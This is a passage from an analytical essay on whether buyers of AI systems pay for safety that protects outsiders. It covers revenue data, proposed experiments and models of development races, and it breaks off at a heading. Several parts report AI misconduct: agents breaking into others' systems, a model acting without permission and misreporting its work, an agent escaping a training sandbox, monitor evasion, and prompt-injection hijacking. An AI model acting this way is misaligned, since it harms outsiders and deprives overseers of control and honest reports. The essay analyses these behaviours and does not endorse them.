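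The revenue figures show no sign that buyers punished OpenAI for its troubles. OpenAI says its annual revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), a repost of a market commentary. That figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published audited accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to the Hindustan Times, which cited its prospectus. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing that cites Bloomberg for the revenue. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from roughly 150% to 45% just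 as OpenAI's troubles became public. Comparing OpenAI's 70% with Anthropic's 45% gives only a rough guide, because growth in run rate matches growth in quarterly revenue only when a company grows steadily.

Ramp's data support the same conclusion. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that in September, the month Australians learned of the Medicare breach, the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points and the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.25. Spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp fell by 13% that month, according to Freedom Bunker. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, weekly spending on OpenAI overtook spending on Anthropic in early September for the first time since February 2024.

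The sceptical argument predicts all this, but several other things changed at the same time. OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive, and thezvi blames Anthropic's slower quarter on the quality of its models and on how it retains the data of customers who use its Fable model. Prices were falling across the market. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins of its own, so customers who wanted to punish carelessness had no obviously blameless developer to switch to. OpenAI might have grown faster if its agents had not broken into other people's computers. At most, the figures show that any loss of customers was too small to stand out against the effects of a new model and lower prices.

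### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that expected customers to pay for its safety precautions would have good reason to tell its investors. OpenAI's IPO filing is still confidential, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, so outsiders can examine only Anthropic's.

Anthropic wrote in a draft IPO filing that "the market will reward" developers' efforts to make AI reliable, trustworthy and secure, which it sees as a duty they all share. Wang and Soni (2026) reported on the draft, which Reuters reviewed in September, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Customers want reliability and security for themselves, so the claim could be true even if nobody paid to protect outsiders. In the same draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear and did not disclose how much it spends on them. It said that new models increase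 customers' usage, which increases revenue.

The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes how Anthropic aims to win business customers. People try Claude, find it valuable and urge their employers to buy it. The magazine also reports that two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Customers that large could make precautions a condition of their contracts, but no public account suggests that they have.

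In its list of risks, Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon, its best-known stand on behalf of outsiders, could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, Nolan reports. It also warns that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If this is right, a careful developer loses part of the benefit of its good record whenever a careless one has a serious accident.

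A prospectus is weak evidence of what customers want. Lawyers write the risk section to protect the company from lawsuits, so they include remote dangers as well as likely ones. The sales pitch is biased too. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If so, the filing may be better evidence of what investors want than of what customers want.

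### How to measure the price of outsiders' safety

To measure what buyers would pay for outsiders' safety, a study has to vary only that safety. Researchers could offer people weekly subscriptions to four equally capable versions of the same assistant.

| Version | Staff may read the user's chats | Each sale pays for an extra hour of tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
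| B | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes |

The difference between what people will pay for B and for A measures how much they value their own privacy, which Zou's users valued at $11.20 a month. The difference between C and A measures how much they value protecting outsiders. Version D shows whether people who have already paid to protect themselves will pay less to protect strangers. An independent laboratory would run the extra tests only if the subscriptions sold, which avoids Ellman's problem of not knowing what the additional money bought.

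A test of whether buyers pay for safety would require participants to spend real money. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, uses a suitable method. After trying several assistants, participants state the most they would pay for a week of each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. Its cost price does not depend on the bids. If that price is $4, someone who bid $7 gets the assistant for $4, while someone who bid $3 gets nothing and pays nothing. Participants do best to bid what the assistant is worth to them, because a lower bid can only make them miss a good deal and a higher one can only make them pay too much.

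The study would not need to be enormous. Suppose the average participant would pay $1 more for C than for A, and that this difference varies between people with a standard deviation of $10. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

(2.8 × 10 / 1)² = 784 people,

which is well under half the size of Zou's sample. They should also offer some participants ten hours of tests instead of one. If the bids hardly move, people are paying for the feeling of having helped, as they seemed to do for the birds in the oil ponds, and nobody could use the result to predict what they would pay to prevent something much worse.

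A second experiment could test whether people pay more to buy from a nonprofit. Participants would choose between a nonprofit and a for-profit that both promise the extra tests, with nobody checking whether they keep the promise. Researchers could then compare any premium people pay the nonprofit with what they pay for tests that an independent laboratory confirms. If people pay nothing extra for confirmed tests, they have no reason to pay a nonprofit extra for being more likely to run the tests.

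Subscribers spending their own money may behave differently from purchasing managers, and businesses matter more to developers' revenue. A service like OpenRouter could show a random half of its customers an independent rating of how often each model attacks other people's systems in tests. Both halves would see the same models, prices and news at the same time, so a new release or a political dispute would affect them equally. Suppose 20% of customers choose the best-rated model without seeing the rating and 23% choose it when they see the rating. If a 5% price cut would also raise the model's share by 3 points, the rating is worth about 5% of the price to these customers.

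Some of that might still be self-interest, since a company whose agent breaks into a supplier's network could face a lawsuit. The service could address this by insuring customers in both groups against such claims. It would also have to give both groups the same figures for reliability and data security, or customers might assume that a good rating meant a better product and pay for that instead.

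## Can safety for outsiders be sold as part of a better product?

One reply to the sceptical argument is that if the work that keeps an AI system from harming outsiders also makes it more useful, customers will pay for that work even if they don't care about outsiders. Outsiders will then get the protection free. This is an objection to the argument's third step, that the precautions that prevent catastrophes do little to improve the product for the customer.

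Suppose the nursing home installs fire sprinklers. They protect the daughter's father and also keep a fire from spreading to the houses next door. She has reason to pay for them even if she never thinks about the neighbours. Economists call benefits that come from a single activity joint products.

### The commercial case for safety

Anthropic's leaders make this case for their own company. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees "synergies" between its safety research and the models that businesses want to buy. Safety researchers study how to make a system do what people intended (alignment) and why it gave a particular answer (interpretability), and businesses care about both. Kate Jensen, formerly Anthropic's head of sales, says many customers choose Claude by asking, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"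 A Salesforce executive told Kahn that clients in finance and health care had pushed his company closer to Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, compares the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. A buyer who sees a dummy fly through the windscreen may still choose that car after learning that the maker has fixed the fault. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" Amodei said, according to *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*.

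The dummy in her example represents someone inside the car. Buyers of heavy cars also want safety, and they get it partly by putting the people they hit in more danger. Other industries have found the word "safe" awkward. Fortune (2026) reports that airlines stopped calling themselves safe because the claim made passengers think about crashes. According to Fortune, Anthropic's warnings have nonetheless persuaded an audience of engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors.

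OpenAI has begun to sell alignment in the same way. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it promises customers that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence" because the model is better aligned. An opinion article in the Observer argues that once every model is clever enough, predictable behaviour will be the only thing left to charge extra for, because it lets a company's lawyers and engineers approve the product.

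If this is right, alignment is one more capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to argue against treating alignment as safety research. It says that aligning a system means making it satisfy people's preferences, and people prefer cleverer systems, so aligning a system also means making it cleverer. On this view, what developers call alignment is mostly "business alignment", or making systems better at the coding, summarising and editing that customers pay for.

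Anthropic's chief executive has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What the buyer gains, and where her money stops

Whether the commercial case holds depends on the precaution. In the nursing-home notation, a buyer pays for a precaution when its cost, *c*, is less than its value to her, *b*. The benefit to outsiders, *h*, does not affect her choice.

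| Effect on the buyer | Nursing home | AI developer | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her | Fire sprinklers | Following instructions, staying within the scope she authorised, resisting hijacking | Above zero |
| Escapes her notice | Proper disposal of clinical waste | Guarding the model against theft, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring systems used inside the company | About zero |
| Annoys her | A ban on evening visits, to keep cars off the street | Refusals, restricted access, delayed release | Below zero |

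The sceptical argument is weakest for precautions that help buyers and strongest for those that annoy them, because the developer then pays for the precaution and also makes its product less valuable to buyers.

Even when a precaution helps the buyer, her money may run out before outsiders are well protected. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on teaching a system to respect limits is worth 20√*x* million to customers and 40√*x* million to outsiders. A developer that can charge customers for the improvement keeps spending until the last million brings in only a million, which happens when

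10/√*x* = 1, or *x* = 100.

If we count the benefit to outsiders, the last million dollars spent is worth 30/√*x* million, so the best amount to spend is $900 million. Outsiders get $400 million worth of protection for free when spending is $100 million, and would get $1.2 billion worth if it rose to $900 million. The daughter wants sprinklers in her father's room and the corridor, but she has no reason to pay for another row along the neighbours' fence.

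A strength of the commercial case is that customers can't free ride on this kind of spending, as they could on protection from a pandemic, because only those who pay get the better-behaved system.

### Precautions that help the buyer

An accountant asks an agent to match invoices to payments. One invoice is missing, so the agent finds a password in an old email and logs in to the supplier's system to fetch it. The agent has now broken into the supplier's system, and the accountant has to explain it. An agent that stays within its authorised scope would have stopped and asked her, which would have been better for both her and the supplier.

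Hijacking an AI agent also hurts both its user and outsiders. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them obeys the attacker instead of its user. It might send the accountant's payroll file to a stranger, or pass the attack on to everyone in her address book. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Some attacks worked on each model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. A business therefore has a selfish reason to prefer a model that is harder to hijack. But this gives a nonprofit no advantage as long as buyers can read such results for themselves.

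### Does safety come free with capability?

If a better product were automatically a safer one, the most capable models would also do best on tests of safety. Ren and colleagues checked this on 26 chat models that existed by 2024. They combined each model's results on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation between two rankings can range from −100%, when one is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are the same.

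| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

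Scores on about half of the safety tests rose strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. The first two rows support the commercial case, since customers want true and helpful answers. The other three count against it. The biosecurity result is close to true by definition, because a model that knows more biology knows more dangerous biology. Such a model can still refuse to share that knowledge, but someone has to pay for the refusals.

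Those models are now very old, and the newer results are mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on two academic exams for models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with higher exam scores did better at customer-service tasks for a shop (a correlation of +0.60), but behaved worse in invented scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). Across 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and the researchers could not rule out that the change was due to chance.

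*PropensityBench* (2025) comes nearest to testing whether the systems people like are also the safe ones. It measures capability using LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. The correlation between a model's popularity there and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions was about 0.10, which is close to zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most popular models and among the most likely to take dangerous actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also popular but much less likely to take them.

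Tests of more recent systems give little support to the idea that models become safer as they become more capable. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of scenarios about human rights, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that hijacking attempts succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

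These studies test whether models become safer as they become more capable, without separate spending on safety. They do not test whether customers would pay for safety, so a low correlation does not count against a developer that spends money on safety separately and charges for it. Such spending seems to work. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores could differ greatly in safety depending on who made them, and the organisers of the hijacking competition concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, likewise reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' weaknesses far more than general improvement would have done. One can therefore still argue that customers will pay for safety they value, but these findings do not support the stronger claim that a developer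 gets that safety free by building a more capable model.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers would mind its faults. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had and hadn't done.

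OpenAI's decision to hold the model back fits the commercial case better than any other decision developers made in 2026. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work serves its customers badly, and in the wrong network it's also a danger to outsiders. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and public-spirited reasons to hold the model back, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each counted. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It told customers that the new model followed their directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

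But customers also want a model that finishes its tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

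The accountant can judge an agent's persistence more easily than its restraint. She sees at once when it leaves half her invoices unmatched, but if it matches them all by logging in somewhere it shouldn't, she may see only a finished job. Customers' complaints will therefore push a developer more towards persistence than restraint, even if customers would want restraint once they knew the facts. OpenAI's testers found these faults before any customer could.

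Contract failure theory suggests that a nonprofit could have an advantage here, because buyers would pay for an agent that reports honestly on its own work but can't easily check whether it does. If a buyer thought a nonprofit less likely to release an agent that hides its mistakes, she might pay it more, but only to avoid her own losses from those mistakes.

### Precautions the buyer never notices

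A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has a copy can run the model. A thief who stole them could remove the model's refusals and use it for anything. The developer's customers would still get the same answers at the same price, so they have little reason to pay for security against theft. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists some of the protections for GPT-6 Astra, including encryption of its saved copies, stricter isolation, and monitoring of everything the model does inside the company.

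OpenAI writes that securing the environments where it trains and tests its models has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and decided case by case which work was safe to restart. The monitoring has worked at least partly. On 20 September, an agent got round a block on internet access during training, where there was no customer to notice the escape or the response. The monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, Mint reports, though OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

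Testing for dangerous capabilities seems just as remote from the customer's interests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an assessment in which experts had Astra attack a well-protected web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them to take control of the computer running the browser. A law firm that wants help with contracts gains nothing from this testing.

However, developers may gain from testing for dangerous capabilities, because a high score can attract customers. OpenAI's launch announcement advertised Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had also used that test in deciding that the model was dangerous enough to restrict. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to run some of these tests, but a much weaker one to act on the results.

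These precautions overlap with the ones that help buyers. The engineers who protect a model's weights, for example, probably make customers' files safer too. But work that protects outsiders doesn't always protect customers, so developers have to choose where to put their effort. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic has always worried too much about possible catastrophes and too little about ordinary harms such as chatbot errors.

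### Precautions the buyer dislikes

GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer gives up to protect outsiders from its own users. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest danger rating, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra's cyber capabilities were critical. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and when the model came out in September, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. Other network defenders were to get access later.

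Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new head of revenue. By restricting those functions, OpenAI held back a product that its sales staff wanted to sell.

Astra's safeguards also burdened ordinary customers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and could slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

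Some friction of this kind is almost unavoidable when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 requests in every million are dangerous, and a filter stops 90 of them while wrongly stopping one harmless request in a thousand. It will stop about 1,000 harmless requests, or about 11 for every dangerous one. The users who sent the harmless requests get a worse product and are no safer than customers of a developer with no filter.

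Some things reduce the conflict. Filters improve, and OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Restricted access may also be worth something to the customers who get it, because a bank looking for weaknesses in its own network is better off if criminals can't use the same tool. And customers tolerate a lot of annoyance from an excellent product, as OpenAI's growing sales that month suggest. They would tolerate less from a developer whose model was no better than its rivals'.

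Even so, fewer limits are usually in the customer's interest. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a rule that barred it from training more capable models without proven safety measures. TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, written for companies' technology chiefs, calls the change "good news" for businesses that want the most advanced AI, because Anthropic can now release models faster. It adds that the change shifts risk onto the companies that use those models, but does not mention anyone else who might bear it.

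### Would the overlap last?

As people hand longer and more important tasks to AI systems, they lose more when a system disobeys or deceives them, so they should be willing to pay more for one that doesn't. This is the best reason to expect customers' and outsiders' interests to move closer together.

Customers can only punish what they notice, however. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of every 10 million. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has a 0.1% chance of a disaster in any year. If a disaster costs the company $10,000 and outsiders $10 million, the company's use of the agent creates an expected loss of $10 a year for itself and $10,000 a year for outsiders. Among 10,000 such customers, there will be about ten disasters a year, and more than 99.8% of the companies will have no trouble. Customers' demands will remove the common faults and leave the rare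 ones, which matter more as systems become able to do more damage.

Obedience does not protect outsiders when the customer is the attacker. A system that follows instructions better is more useful to someone planning a break-in or an epidemic, and only refusals and restrictions prevent that use. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first gave a model its second-highest rating for cyber danger. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rating and is also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). As a result, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters again. The same release therefore gave customers documents that followed their directions more closely, but also more of the restrictions they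 dislike. If that pattern continues, a growing share of safety work will be the kind customers have least reason to pay for.

A system might also please its customers while hiding its faults from everyone. In a mild case in 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. According to The Observer, the model told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices that they were "speaking their truth". The market and the company corrected the fault within days, when OpenAI withdrew the update. But this fault was easy to see, and it harmed users rather than outsiders.

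Harder cases would leave fewer signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to misbehave in these tests, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. But a customer could not tell a system that behaves well from one that has learned to look as if it does.

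Published test results do not settle the matter either. In the test that OpenAI cites to reassure customers, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran different simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to make unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people install. Both results could be true because each test covers only some situations. The accountant who reads OpenAI's figure learns something about how Astra behaves in OpenAI's test. The people who would install the corrupted software have more reason to read the institute's results, but they do not decide whether to buy the model.

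## Does a race turn a missing advantage into a penalty?

If customers don't pay for outsiders' safety, a nonprofit earns nothing extra for taking costly precautions, though it might keep the customers it has. In a race it may not keep them, because precautions take months as well as money. If customers go to whoever has the most capable system, a developer that spends those months on safety loses business it would otherwise have won.

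### A race between teams that all fear disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can make every competitor careless, even though a disaster would be the worst outcome for each of them. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *y* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *y*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *y* and otherwise causes a disaster.

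A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety level by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *ye* to it, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But with *n* teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

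*ye*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *y* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take full precautions. With *μ* at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Having more teams, or more enmity between them, raises the danger. A higher *μ* lowers it because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. When *μ* is 2, even two bitter rivals would take full precautions.

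In the model, teams are less safe when they know more about each other. If they know all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. For two bitter rivals with *μ* at 1, that lead averages a third, and the chance of disaster is 67%, up from 50% when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. AI developers publish their test scores and can try each other's products, so the real market is far from the 50% case, which is the safest in the model.

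Nonprofit status would help in this model only if it lowered *e*. A team whose founders wanted safe AI to exist, and did not expect to get rich from it, might not mind much who built it. In this spirit, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building highly advanced AI first. Armstrong and colleagues likewise favoured merging teams, since that reduces the number of competitors.

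### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

The finance scholar David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two rivals are deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is worth *V* if it turns out to be safe, which has probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose *D*. More time spent on safety research raises *π*. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets nothing, so the payoffs are

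leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

Each side prefers to lead whenever its expected payoff from leading is larger than its expected payoff from not leading. The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and they race as soon as *V* is above *I*/*π*. But deploying is profitable only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

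Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 90% and *D* is 1,000. The rivals race once *V* passes 11, although deployment has a negative expected payoff until *V* passes 122. At a *V* of 100, the leader expects to lose 20, but the follower expects to lose 100, so both try to lead. If *D* were 10,000, the first threshold would stay at 11 and the second would rise to 1,122. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't discourage racing, but it widens the range of *V* in which the rivals race at an expected loss.

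The result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival deploys if you don't. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, its payoff would be 0, and no one would choose to lose 20 instead. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who studied the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can last if the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of being first.

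The other strong assumption is that the winner takes everything. Today's market doesn't look like that, since Ramp's October figures show more than 40% of businesses paying Anthropic and more than 40% paying OpenAI. Tan shows that sharing the prize weakens the race. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of the system's value would make both rivals wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. But he argues that racing for AGI is different from ordinary commercial competition, because the first to have it could dominate everyone else. His conclusion depends more on whether that is true than on the algebra.

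Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. Being first is then worth an extra

*D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival),

which he calls the saviour premium. If it puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the premium is 100, and it would pay 10 to deploy a system with no commercial value at all, just to keep the rival from going first. The developer that worries most about catastrophe can therefore be the keenest to race.

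A milder version of this happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model when the teams differ. Suppose one team has no enmity and cares only about avoiding disaster, while its rival keeps to a safety level of 0.5. With *μ* at 1, the first team does best with a safety level of about 0.83, because winning somewhat more often prevents more disasters than being perfectly safe. So a safety-minded nonprofit would also give up some safety in order to protect outsiders.

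Tan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, along with the heads of OpenAI and xAI, as an example of this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says his company's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and use "market-like forces" to spread them, not to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. But he admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

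### Two developers and everyone else

Neither model includes people outside the race. The following example adds them, with invented numbers.

Two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of disaster is 2% if a careful developer wins and 10% if a fast one does. A disaster costs each developer 100 and outsiders 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the winner keeps the prize even if there is a disaster.

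If one developer is fast and the other careful, the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. The fast developer expects 80 − 8.4 = 71.6, and the careful one expects 20 − 8.4 = 11.6.

| | Risk of disaster | Developers' payoffs | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 48 each | 200 |
| One careful, one fast | 8.4% | 11.6 and 71.6 | 840 |
| Both fast | 10% | 40 each | 1,000 |

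A developer whose rival is careful gets 71.6 by being fast and 48 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets 40 by being fast and 11.6 by being careful. Each developer does better by being fast, whatever its rival does, so both are fast and get 40 each, although they would have got 48 each if both had been careful. The penalty for being careful when the rival is fast is 28.4.

Suppose one of them is a nonprofit whose managers value the prize at only 60 because they cannot take it as cash. Being fast still gives them a higher payoff, 39.6 rather than 28 against a careful rival and 20 rather than 3.6 against a fast one. Care would be the better choice against a fast rival only if they valued the prize at about 5 or less.

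Customers could remove the penalty by paying more to a careful winner. If its rival is fast, the prize would have to be worth 242 to the careful developer instead of 100. The evidence on what buyers pay for outsiders' safety suggests they would pay far less than that.

A developer that counted all the harm to outsiders as its own would be careful even against a fast rival, because its expected loss would be about 828, compared with 960 if it were fast. But it would lower the risk of disaster only from 10% to 8.4%, since the fast rival would usually win, and the expected harm to outsiders would fall by 160. If both developers were careful, the risk would be 2%, the expected harm to outsiders would fall by 800, and both developers would be better off.

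Most developers presumably count some of the outside harm but not all of it. In the example, a developer would need to count about 18% of it to be careful against a fast rival, but only about 4% against a careful one. A developer that counted 10% would therefore do whatever its rival did.

All this depends on how much being fast raises a developer's odds of winning. If it raised them only to 53 to 47, each developer would do better by being careful whatever the other did, even without caring about outsiders. A little evidence suggests that short delays hurt a developer less than the example implies. OpenAI went seven weeks this autumn without the flagship model it had planned to release, and the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI was 40.6% in both September and October. But OpenAI had a strong model on sale throughout, and a nonprofit that was always a few months behind would not.

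### A race that needs shareholders' money

A developer also has to pay for the computers and staff that make it fast. A nonprofit can't sell shares to raise that money, but it can use donations, loans and its own surplus.

Loans are a poor fit for this kind of venture. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion and has a one in five chance of becoming worth $100 billion, but will otherwise be worth nothing. On average it is worth $20 billion, so investors could reasonably pay $10 billion for half of it. A lender would also lose everything four times out of five, so to break even it would have to ask for $50 billion back, which is 400% interest.

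OpenAI began as a pure nonprofit and gave that up in stages.

| Date | Step | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Founded as a nonprofit | $1 billion pledged; about $130 million received in donations over the years |
| 2019 | Adds a "capped-profit" company, with returns to the first investors limited to 100 times their stake | $1 billion from Microsoft |
| 2023 | Same form | A reported $10 billion more from Microsoft |
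| October 2024 | Same form, but investors can ask for their money back if it does not restructure within two years | $6.6 billion |
| March 2025 | Agrees a funding round led by SoftBank, which may shrink to $20 billion without a restructuring that year | Up to $40 billion |
| October 2025 | Becomes a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap | Microsoft holds about 27%, staff and other investors 47%, the Foundation 26% |

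OpenAI said in 2019 that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Under its cap on returns, someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. By the end of 2024, OpenAI said that investors on the scale it now needed wanted conventional shares. Up to $20 billion from the last rounds before the recapitalisation depended on the change. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

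The $40 billion round was about 300 times the total donations the nonprofit had received. This supports the legal scholars who attribute nonprofit developers' weakness to a lack of capital. But the evidence comes from one company, whose leaders chose to compete at the frontier. A nonprofit that studied other developers' models, or built smaller ones, would need far less money.

A good reply to the capital argument is that a charity can control a business that sells shares. OpenAI's Foundation kept control through the recapitalisation, and Anthropic's trust did not stop it from raising a record sum from the public in November. Investors evidently don't insist on ordinary control when they expect large enough returns. So the bar on selling equity handicaps only the pure nonprofit, and a founder can avoid it by having the nonprofit control a company that sells shares. But customers then lose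 the assurance a pure nonprofit would give them.

A pure nonprofit pays no dividends, so it could instead reinvest all its profits. If it had Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and kept a fifth of it, it would have about $3.4 billion a quarter to reinvest. At that rate, it would need six years to collect the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in one sale of shares, though growth would shorten the wait. But reinvestment mainly helps a developer that is already near the front, and its for-profit rivals can reinvest their profits too.

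### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

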